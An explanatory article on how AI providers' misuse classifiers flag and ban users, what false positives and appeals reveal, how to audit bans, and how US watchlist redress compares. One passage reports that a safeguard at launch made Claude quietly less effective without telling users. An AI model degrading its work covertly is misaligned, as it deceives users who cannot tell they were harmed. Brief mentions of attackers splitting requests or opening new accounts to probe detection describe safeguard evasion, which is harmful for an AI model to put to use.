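# Redress for people wrongly flagged by AI misuse detection

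## How AI providers flag and restrict accounts

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all prohibit certain uses of their AI models, including help with cyberattacks, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Their users send far more text than staff could read, so the companies use misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that score prompts, outputs or account activity for signs of prohibited use. A flag is a record that a classifier or human reviewer has marked an account or conversation as suspected misuse. A restriction is any action the provider then takes against the user, from blocking one answer to imposing a permanent ban.

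A flag on conduct that broke no rule is a false positive. Providers admit to producing them, and Anthropic's help page *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company's filters can produce both false positives and false negatives. An innocent user wants to know what she is supposed to have done, but the provider has a reason not to tell her, because the same explanation could alert a real attacker that they had been detected, or show them how. This is usually called tipping off.

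### From a score to a flagged account

Suppose a security engineer wants to know whether a program her firm bought has a flaw that intruders could use. The firm has only the compiled program, which a computer can run, and not the source code that the programmers wrote. With her employer's approval, she gives the file to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use in September 2026, and asks it to look for weaknesses.

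Her request is first screened by a probe, a small classifier that uses little compute and reads the model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes to produce text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it marks as related to cybersecurity. The engineer's request clearly is, so its score passes the threshold for escalation. This doesn't affect her yet, but the exchange now goes to a second classifier, a language model that uses more compute. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the request.

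The second stage exists partly to protect innocent users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can make frequent errors because it only escalates queries. In a month of use on an earlier model, a system of this design refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. These errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. If they were spread evenly, someone who sends twenty queries a day would be wrongly refused about once every hundred days.

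OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the type is high-risk. For some riskier uses, a classifier can also pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

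In the engineer's case, the second stage blocks the request, as Anthropic intends. Attackers often have no source code, so the company treats searching for flaws in compiled programs as mainly an offensive technique, though it acknowledges that some people do it for innocent reasons. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to block that use, so it would not count this one. But the engineer broke no rule, so her flag is a false positive by the definition above. Anyone reading a company's error figures needs to know which definition the company uses.

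Providers also choose which queries to block, and they can revise that choice. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the preceding model, with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. It then rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in testing the change cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. A student whose question was blocked in July could have had the same question answered a month later.

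Providers also assess accounts by looking for patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set level of risk for deeper automated review, and the patterns it looks for include repeated attempts to chain several software flaws into one attack. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, which *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) presents as a way to find abuse that shows only in aggregate. This can help catch an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking pieces. However, the volume of requests distinguishes an attacker only from someone like a curious student, and not from an engineer who tests software for a living and sends such requests all day.

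Whether a person reviews a flagged account depends on the provider, the subject and sometimes the customer's contract. OpenAI describes human review as routine for suspected violence. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI's system card provides for manual review only "in certain cases". Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, which is older and undated, describes automated actions triggered by rules and thresholds, with people auditing the classifiers and deciding edge cases. Google may have employees read the flagged prompts of cloud customers on its standard online terms, but by default it exempts customers who have a master agreement. The exemption protects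 businesses' confidential material, but it may also leave nobody at Google able to read the prompts and see that the classifier was wrong.

### What each restriction costs

A blocked answer delays the user and occasionally costs them money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, including requests blocked on biology grounds, so a biologist blocked by mistake still pays. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the further reason that these classifiers have the lowest false positive rates.

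On most Anthropic products, when Fable's safeguards block a request, the system re-runs it on an older or less capable model and shows a notice. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. This matters little for a casual question, but professional biologists lose most of the stronger model's benefit, and Anthropic advises them against relying on Fable. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

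The notice itself is useful, because someone who gets poorer answers without knowing that a safeguard caused them can't tell that she has anything to complain about. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, one safeguard, aimed at people developing rival frontier models, was to make Claude less effective without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage describing it on his blog. Anthropic's help page now lists that area among those that trigger a visible switch.

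Other measures also affect an account's unrelated requests. If OpenAI's systems score a run of cyber or biology requests as risky, the company may temporarily run extra checks on every request from the account, which slows them all. OpenAI says a notice of these checks does not in itself mean it has found a violation. It also moves accounts that it rates as higher-risk to a setting in which the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests, those that could serve attack or defence. Anthropic may make its filters more sensitive for repeat violators. For an innocent user, a more sensitive filter can produce more flags from the same behaviour, and those flags can prolong the scrutiny.

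A warning does not immediately restrict a user's account. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as a chance to adjust one's usage. But OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a penalty, according to *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, its page on content moderation. A mistaken warning that nobody corrects may therefore lead to a heavier penalty if the user is wrongly flagged again.

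Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can temporarily lose access when suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period, with an appeal for those who need access sooner. If a business does not attach a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation because of one user's behaviour. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* describes a similar but optional measure, in which businesses pass along scrambled user IDs so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one person.

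A ban removes the account and whatever the user has built up in it. Anthropic lets banned individuals log in to export their data, though it may limit the export depending on the violation. OpenAI may close a banned person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Google's penalties can extend beyond its AI products. Its *Abuse monitoring* lists permanent loss of other Google services as a last resort for serious violations by developers who use Gemini in their own software. Elsewhere, Google warns that repeated misuse of its AI products may restrict the user's Google account, which for many people also holds their mail and photographs. Bans are meant to be rare, at least for ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* reserves them for "egregious behavior" and describes warnings and blocked responses as the typical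 outcome.

A mistaken ban is a more serious problem when it covers a whole organisation. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm. Belo's chief technology officer, Molina, complained publicly that he did not know which rule the firm had broken. He also said that staff had lost integrations and conversation histories as well as the tool, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic restored the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, classed the disruption as actual harm in *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The description of the damage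 is Molina's own, but the loss of access is not in doubt.

A provider can quickly reopen an account, but it has no comparable way to call off an investigation after reporting a user to the authorities. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and Anthropic reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases.

### Bans that have nothing to do with misuse

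Providers also restrict accounts for reasons unrelated to what users ask a model to do, such as payment with a stolen card, sign-up from a country the company does not serve, or a shared login. Published totals often combine these cases with misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its description of that total covers its terms of service and supported-region policy as well as its Usage Policy, but its description of the total for the first half of 2025 mentioned only the Usage Policy, so readers cannot tell from the two totals how much misuse grew. OpenAI's warnings are similarly broad and can be prompted by harassment, a shared access key or merely abnormal usage.

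OpenAI also restricts accounts based on age. It applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and dangerous challenges when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager is wrongly restricted, even though nobody has accused her of wrongdoing.

These errors call for different evidence. An identity document can settle a dispute about age, and a billing record may settle one about location. A reviewer has to read the conversation to judge what the engineer meant to do with a software flaw, because no document can settle that. If an intruder uses a stolen account to write malware, the flag correctly identifies misuse, but the account's owner didn't commit it. This is presumably why OpenAI asks people appealing a warning for the dates of any suspected compromise.

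### Redress and contestability

Redress is the whole process of finding a wrongful restriction, reversing it and repairing its effects. Contestability is a narrower term for a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. To challenge a restriction, they first need notice of it. They also need a statement of reasons, which explains which rule they allegedly broke, by what conduct, and how the provider detected it. They can then appeal by asking the provider to review the restriction and reverse it.

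An appeal form does not make a decision contestable if the user has to guess what they are accused of. Belo had a form and got its accounts back, so it received much of what redress involves, with very little contestability. Redress is also possible without any appeal. A provider that discovers a faulty classifier could review the bans it caused and restore the accounts of people who never complained.

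### Security watchlists as a comparison

Governments faced much of this problem earlier with watchlists, which are lists of suspected threats that officials check when someone travels or applies for something such as a visa. People are listed on suspicion and may never have been charged with a crime. Agencies keep the criteria secret because they fear real suspects would adapt to them, and OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report for the same reason. Very few travellers are planning an attack and very few AI users are building a weapon, so a screening system with a low error rate can still stop many innocent people. Listed people have taken governments to court over what an agency must tell them and who must check its work. AI providers have no comparable record of their own to draw on.

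Account bans by AI providers differ from government no-fly lists in several ways. Providers are private companies, and constitutional guarantees of fair procedure mostly bind governments. Their customers can also usually go elsewhere. Someone banned from Claude can open ChatGPT the same afternoon, while a person barred from flying has no similar alternative. This lowers the stakes for many users, though less for a firm that has built its work around one model or a specialist who needs a capability that few companies offer. A watchlist entry may rest on an informant or an intercepted call, which a government cannot disclose without exposing its source. Much of the evidence against an AI user is her own conversation, which she has already seen, so the provider mainly has to protect its detection method.

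Detection methods are harder to protect when banned users can open new accounts. A suspected terrorist cannot easily change identity at the border, but a banned attacker may need little more than another email address. The attacker can use the next account to test what an explanation revealed, or open accounts just to collect explanations. Providers try to detect returning users, but when they fail, the ban most affects people who obey it.

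## Estimating how many flagged users are innocent

To estimate how many flagged users are innocent, a provider needs to know how many users are misusing the service as well as how often its misuse classifier makes mistakes. Very few users engage in the most serious kinds of misuse.

### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all users who really are misusing the service. The detection rate is the share of those misusers whom the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who really are misusing the service. It follows from the other three:

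precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top of the fraction counts the correct flags and the bottom counts all flags. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a collection of phishing websites for testing detectors, gives the same formula and notes that precision falls with the base rate even when the classifier stays the same.

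Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are misusing it. Its classifier flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 9,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so about eleven in twelve flagged users are innocent (a precision of about 8%). Accuracy is of little use here, because the classifier sorts 99.9% of users correctly even though most of its flags are wrong, and a classifier that never flagged anybody would score 99.99%.

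This example assumes a base rate, but a real provider doesn't know its own because it can count only the misusers it has caught. With 1,000 misusers instead of 10,000, the same classifier would have a precision below 1%. With a million, which is more plausible for spam than for weapons research, its precision would be 90%. Because base rates differ between types of misuse, a provider can't quote one precision for all of its rules.

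Running more classifiers increases the number of innocent users flagged. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several at once, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent users and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag almost 1% of those users, or about a million people in the example.

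### What a second check adds

Now suppose a reviewer, human or automated, examines each flag and keeps 95% of the correct ones but only 2% of the wrong ones. That leaves 8,550 misusers and about 2,000 innocent users flagged, and precision rises to about 81%.

The improvement is easier to see in odds. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a misuser as an innocent user (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds that a user is a misuser from about 1:10,000 to 9:100. The reviewer is 47.5 times as likely to keep a correct flag as a wrong one, which raises the odds to a little over 4:1. However, the reviewer also clears 450 misusers.

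This multiplication assumes that the reviewer can recognize innocent users whom the classifier wrongly flagged. If both react to the same thing, such as a request that mentions attack code, the reviewer will repeat many of the classifier's mistakes. A reviewer who kept half of the wrong flags would raise precision only to about 15%. A reviewer who kept all of them would lower precision slightly, to 7.9%, by discarding some correct flags and no wrong ones.

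Running the same classifier again adds little as a second check. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) sent 2,332 invented messages and conversations three times through a commercial service that screens text for fraud and bullying, and the decision changed in 3.2% of cases. Combining different kinds of classifier works better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the probe and the language model in Anthropic's two-stage system made errors that were more independent of each other than those of two language models. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence that the pair catches more attackers than that it spares more innocent users.

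Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. Someone who sees a high score before opening the conversation may read it looking for reasons to agree.

### Error rates that developers have published

Several developers and outside testers published error rates in 2025 and 2026, but they counted different things. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early system on two sets of chemistry questions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe built at Reflection AI. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's safeguards on biology requests.

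| Source | Harmless material | Unit | Wrongly flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Chemistry questions from a broad academic test | Question | 1.5% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Graduate-level chemistry questions | Question | 26% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A month of real Claude traffic | Query | About 0.05% at most |
| Alfano and colleagues | 3,217 coding sessions | Session | 0.09% or 0.56% |
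| Alfano and colleagues | 750 cybersecurity requests | Request | 2.0% or 5.7% |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Biology requests | Request | 1% |
| OpenAI, SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra | Biology requests | Request | 4.7% |
| Tuzhykov | English texts about fraud, gambling and bullying | Message or conversation | 1.3% |

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, so it includes any that deserved refusal. The two figures in each of Alfano and colleagues' rows come from a stricter and a looser alarm threshold. The looser one catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. SecureBio's results show a similar trade-off. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also refused harmless requests at nearly five times the rate.

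Some developers publish detection rates without the false positive rates that the formula also needs. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports detection rates for its monitor of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set, but gives no false positive rate alongside them. OpenAI does acknowledge that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

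A classifier can also look more reliable on a test set than it would be in use. Half of Tuzhykov's test cases were harmful, and 95.7% of the cases flagged by the detector for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) were harmful. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same measured error rates would mean that about 18% of flagged messages were harmful. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for uncertainty in both error rates, is 8.3%.

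None of the rates in the table is measured per account, and a per-message rate is a poor substitute. If 0.05% of harmless queries are wrongly refused and the errors are random, someone who sends 600 harmless queries a month has about a 26% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A provider that restricted accounts after a single flag would wrongly restrict about a quarter of such users every month. Waiting for three flags in a month would cut that to about 0.4%.

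But errors aren't spread randomly across users. If a security engineer made 600 requests a month, each with a 2% risk of a false flag (the lower of Alfano and colleagues' two figures for cybersecurity), she would get about 12 false flags a month, so the three-flag rule would not protect her, though it would protect almost everyone else. Her real risk is probably lower, because the 2% figure comes from test requests designed to reveal false refusals, but even if it were several times lower, she would still cross the threshold in most months.

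### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals for every half-year since July 2024. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the restriction reversed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversed | Bans appealed | Overturn rate | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
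| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The higher overturn rate could be due to more careless banning, more careful review of appeals, or a wave of bans on grounds that users can easily disprove. Anthropic also broadened its description of what the total covers, but this is a less likely explanation because the broader description already applied to the second half of 2025, before the jump.

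The 0.37% is neither the share of bans that were mistakes nor the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the number of wrongful bans divided by the number of innocent users, including the great majority whom Anthropic never banned. In the invented case, that rate was 0.1%, even though 92% of the flagged users were innocent.

The 0.37% figure probably underestimates the share of bans that were wrongful, because 96.5% of bans drew no appeal. Some users who didn't appeal were guilty and knew it, but others may have missed the notice, given up or opened another account. The published counts don't show how many wrongly banned users appealed. Assuming Anthropic's reviewers decided every appeal correctly, there were 84,000 wrongful bans if half of those users appealed, and 840,000, or 7.4% of all bans, if one in twenty did.

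The 10.6% doesn't tell us what share of banned users are innocent either, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Guilty users also appeal, since they have little to lose, and each failed appeal lowers the overturn rate. Providers can also discourage appeals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) warns that misusing the complaints process may itself lead to action, which might deter both guilty users and nervous innocent ones.

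Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions, and some of the reversals concern bans that had nothing to do with misuse.

Overturn rates vary widely among larger online platforms. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from them. In the second half of 2025, platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their original decisions, wholly or in part, in 39.1% of the complaints they decided. The rate was 93.5% for the shopping site SHEIN, 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube. The companies define complaints differently, and YouTube alone issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may not mean that it makes the fewest mistakes.

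Some users took their disputes to bodies independent of the platforms. Those bodies decided 7,770 cases and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. That rate may be high because only people with strong cases persist that far, or because the platforms' own reviewers are too reluctant to admit error, and we can't tell which from these counts.

A platform can report high accuracy and still have a high overturn rate. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. Even if only 0.8% of those removals were wrong, that would be about 220,000 wrongful removals, enough to account for many successful complaints.

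Comparable figures from AI providers are scarce. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide counts of government data requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's narrative report to the EU for 2024 has a heading on accuracy and the possible rate of error, under which OpenAI cites a 42% improvement in a moderation model's score. That score averages performance over every possible alarm threshold, so readers can't work out how many mistakes the model made at the threshold OpenAI used.

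OpenAI publishes its EU counts for 2025 in separate templates. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the templates count some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content, so dividing appeals by suspensions would not give the share of suspended users who appealed. Google's entries in the platform comparison are for Search, YouTube and Shopping, not Gemini. For Search, Google disclosed 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

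### Auditing a random sample

A provider can estimate how many banned users are innocent by having reviewers decide a random sample of bans afresh, including bans that nobody contested. This can give a much better estimate than counting appeals.

Suppose they examine 1,000 bans and find 30 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. Wilson intervals stay reliable when errors are rare. A sample of 1,000 gives about the same precision for 11 million bans as for 100,000. If a 3% error rate held for Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, about 342,000 would have been wrong, eight times the number it reversed. The 3% rate is only an illustration, but the appeal totals can't confirm it or rule it out.

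Finding no errors would not prove that there were none. With zero wrong bans in 1,000, the upper limit on the error rate is still 0.38%. Similarly, Alfano and colleagues found that three language-model classifiers flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the stricter threshold, which gives an upper limit of 0.12%.

Random selection doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes, which can make the estimate much too high when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 2% of guilty accounts and wrongly uphold bans on 20% of innocent ones. If only 13 of the 1,000 banned users were innocent, the reviewers would still report about 30 wrongful bans, because they would correctly clear about ten innocent users and mistakenly clear about twenty guilty ones. The true figure would be 1.3%, well outside the interval.

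So the provider also has to measure how accurate its reviewers are. It could give them some accounts whose status it already knows, such as ones its own staff created to imitate attackers and legitimate researchers. Reviewers should not see the classifier's score or the original decision, and the accounts they review should include some that the provider never banned, so that they can't assume guilt. Having two people judge each case separately would show how often the rules are unclear.

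Bans that reviewers can't assess for lack of evidence need to be counted separately. A provider that keeps no record of some customers' conversations can't tell whether it banned those customers correctly. If reviewers examined 1,000 bans, found 30 wrong and could not decide another 100, the share of wrong bans is between 3% and 13%, before allowing for sampling error.

The provider should also sample misuse bans separately from bans over payment or location, and preferably sample each kind of misuse separately. Otherwise, millions of correct spam bans could hide errors in enforcing a cybersecurity rule. Reviewing 1,000 accounts at half an hour each would take only 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work.

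An audit of bans can't measure how much misuse the classifier missed. In the invented case, only one in 100,000 unflagged users is misusing the system, so a sample of 1,000 of them would almost certainly include no misuse.

### Testing who bears the errors

Specialists receive a disproportionate share of false flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a false positive rate 17 times higher on graduate-level chemistry than on easier questions. That system is now old, and larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives for the same resistance to attack, but the pattern persists in newer work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate language-model classifiers did. Alfano and colleagues' probe, at the looser threshold, flagged harmless security requests ten times as often as whole coding sessions, even though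 a long session gives it far more chances for a false alarm.

The evidence on language is weaker. Tuzhykov found false positive rates of 4.3% on texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% on texts in English, but the intervals overlapped. All seven wrong flags in Ukrainian fell on texts that closely copied a harmful message but left out the harmful part. To separate language from content, Tuzhykov also compared 238 English cases with their Ukrainian translations. The system got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian, a difference that chance could easily produce. These results come from one commercial service and a set of invented messages, so they can't settle the matter for Claude or ChatGPT. But a provider could use the same method by translating harmless requests into every major language it serves and comparing the results.

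An audit tests the whole process up to the ban, while translated requests test only the classifier. But a general audit will usually include too few people from any one group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled bans involved Ukrainian speakers and three of those 50 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. To compare groups, the provider would need a separate sample from each. With 1,000 bans per group, it could distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 6%.

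Even then, comparing groups by the share of their bans that are wrong can mislead. Suppose two countries each have a million users, and in both the classifier flags 90% of misusers and 0.1% of innocent users. If one country has 100 misusers and the other has 1,000, about 92% of flags are wrong in the first and 53% in the second, although an innocent user is equally likely to be flagged in either. The provider should therefore also estimate wrongful bans per 100,000 innocent users in each group. It can do this approximately for countries and languages, because it knows roughly how many users each has and nearly all of them are innocent.

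Wrongful flags are harder to estimate by profession, because providers rarely know what their users do for a living. A provider could ask working biologists and security engineers to contribute harmless requests from their jobs, then run these through the classifiers in their original order and volume. Testing the requests in isolation would not show how flags build up on one account.

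## How the US terrorist watchlist handled errors and appeals

The US government set up its terrorist watchlist after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that its agencies would share one record of people who might pose a terrorist threat. The list covers more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The FBI runs it through the Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025. The list holds identifying details such as names, dates of birth, photographs and fingerprints. Agencies keep the evidence behind each listing in separate databases, so a border officer who finds a match has little way to judge whether the suspicion is sound.

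### Who goes on the list

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described the list in two recent public reports. The August 2025 report, *Terrorist Watchlist*, covers nominations and appeals for "US persons", meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents. The 2026 report, also titled *Terrorist Watchlist*, covers how local police use the list.

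A listing begins when an intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates someone. The information may come from the agency's own investigations, an embassy or a foreign government. The agency reviews its nominations and sends those connected with international terrorism to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a central database of classified evidence. The FBI handles purely domestic cases, and only the FBI can nominate people for them. The screening centre then checks the nomination again and makes the final decision.

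The usual standard for adding someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. The nominating official must point to specific information that, taken with all the circumstances, makes it reasonable to suspect that the person has engaged in terrorism, is doing so or intends to, including by preparing or helping with an attack.

Reasonable suspicion is well short of proof. It has no fixed probability, but suppose it meant a 30% chance of involvement in terrorism and everyone on the list only just met it. Officials could then apply the standard perfectly and still list 70 innocent people for every 30 guilty ones. Under the list's own rules, none of those 70 listings would be an error, just as Anthropic does not count a block as a false positive if it meant to block that use. An innocent person who seeks redress can lose because the reviewer asks whether the evidence meets the standard, not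 whether the person is a terrorist.

The critics writing in Just Security, who had criticized the watchlists in a 2023 Brennan Center report, consider the standard far too lax. They object that nominators may rely on race, religion or national origin as long as it is not the only reason. They think almost any second factor would meet that condition.

The list has several parts, with different criteria and effects:

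| Part of the list | Who goes on it | Possible effects on US persons |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and also pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of violent terrorism that they are capable of carrying out | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, and sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
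| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee List's further criteria | Much the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the No Fly or Selectee Lists | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | People who fall short of the standard but have links to known or suspected terrorists | For citizens, loss of faster airport screening; for permanent residents, closer immigration checks |

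The criteria for the No Fly List are public, even though meeting them has heavier consequences than meeting any other watchlist criteria. They describe what officials suspect listed people of, but include very little about how officials come to suspect it.

Agencies also consult the list when they handle passports, visas, security clearances and gun background checks. Being listed doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Several people have alleged that being listed led to frozen bank accounts.

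### Neither confirming nor denying

As a general policy, the government neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the list. Officials argue that suspects who learned they were listed might work out the sources or methods behind the listing, and then change their behaviour or destroy evidence. When a police officer's computer shows a possible match during a traffic stop, the alert includes instructions to call the screening centre and not to mention the list to the driver.

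Officials also can't tell people that they aren't on the list, because refusing to answer anyone else would then confirm that they are. A traveller searched at random at an airport therefore can't find out that the watchlist had nothing to do with it. Most complaints seem to come from travellers whose trouble was unrelated to the watchlist. US persons sent roughly 20,000 inquiries to the government's redress programme for travellers between December 2021 and September 2023, and GAO found that only 289, about 1.5%, concerned the watchlist.

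Requests under the Freedom of Information Act rarely help, because an agency may reply that it can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. One exception to this policy is that US persons who could not board a flight because of the No Fly List may learn of their listing through the redress programme.

Officials sometimes also disclose the reasons for a decision without revealing whether the person is on the watchlist. When the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, refuses or revokes a transport worker's credential, it may send a letter summarizing the adverse information behind the decision. This gives the worker specific information to respond to, which most people on the list never receive.

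### Mistaken identity, unjustified listings and stale listings

Mistaken identity affects people who aren't on the list but share a name, date of birth or other detail with someone who is. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that 41% of the encounters that officers and agencies referred to the screening centre in 2022 turned out not to match anyone on the list. The share had been only slightly higher, at 43.4%, from 2003 to 2007.

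This figure means that the initial match had a precision of at most 59% at recognizing listed people, whether or not they belonged on the list. It doesn't mean that officials wrongly stop 41% of travellers, because the count leaves out the great majority, whose details match nothing.

Matching could have improved even though the rate stayed flat, if agencies began to refer weaker matches as their tools got better. The government introduced a new kind of identifying data in 2023 and applied it to the whole list in 2024, too late to affect the 2022 figure. The board recommended that agencies test whether the new data reduces misidentification.

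The call to the screening centre is a fairly independent second check, because its analysts can consult other databases. But the person may be searched or detained in the meantime, and the check happens only if the officer calls. Of 26 law enforcement entities that GAO interviewed in four states, 12 said that officers did not consistently report possible matches when they should. GAO was concerned about the accuracy of the records, but a missed call can also harm the driver, because the officer may go on believing that he has stopped a suspected terrorist.

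An unjustified listing may result from information that was false from the start, or from someone entering an innocent traveller's details in a suspect's record by mistake. Repeated nomination reviews should catch some of these errors, but a reviewer who sees only the same false report has no particular reason to doubt it. Watchlist records can now include "substantive mitigating information", which probably means information suggesting that the person is not a threat. Agencies would not let the board publish details, so outsiders can't tell how much of this information the records contain or whether reviewers give it any weight.

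A listing becomes outdated when a person's circumstances change, for example when they break off contact with a suspect. More careful nominations would not prevent this, because the listing may have been correct when it was made, so someone has to review the file again. The screening centre is supposed to review listings of US persons biannually, but GAO recommended that it develop a way to monitor whether it keeps to that schedule. The oversight board confirmed that the government prioritizes gathering new terrorism information over reviewing old information.

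People can help their own case most when they have been mistaken for someone else, because a copy of their passport may settle the matter without officials disclosing anything. To correct an outdated listing, a person could offer proof that their circumstances have changed, if they can guess which circumstances matter. Someone listed because of a false report can offer little more than a general denial unless they know what the report contains.

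### The redress process, stage by stage

The government has had a formal redress process since January 2005. In September 2007 the agencies signed a memorandum standardizing it, according to a Terrorist Screening Center fact sheet. Travellers now apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the TSA administers. Litigation led the government to revise the No Fly List procedure in 2015, and people on that list can now go through two further stages.

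The first stage is for people who have had trouble while travelling, such as repeated searches, long delays at the border or being refused boarding. If the watchlist appears to be involved, the inquiry goes to the screening centre's redress office, which consults the agencies responsible for the listing. The centre may then keep, change or remove the listing. The applicant receives a letter, which may say that the government has made any necessary changes to their records and may give them a number to use when booking flights. The letter usually doesn't reveal whether they were ever on the list, so someone who has just been removed could get much the same letter as someone who was never listed.

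Stage two is open only to US persons on the No Fly List who completed stage one after an airline refused to let them board. They can ask the government to confirm their status and, "where possible", to give its reasons. They can then submit evidence in reply. This stage took a median of about a year, according to the oversight board.

In stage three, the head of the TSA makes the final decision, and may keep the person on the No Fly List, remove them, move them to a less restrictive list, or send the case back to the screening centre to reconsider. This stage also took a median of about a year. Someone who went through both stages could easily wait two years, still unable to fly.

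At the time of GAO's audit, the agencies had set no overall time frames for watchlist inquiries at any stage. But they can apparently recheck a file quickly when they have to. Under an informal policy, if the redress office learns that an applicant has also filed a lawsuit, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send updates that might affect the listing. The centre may remove the person from the watchlist as a result.

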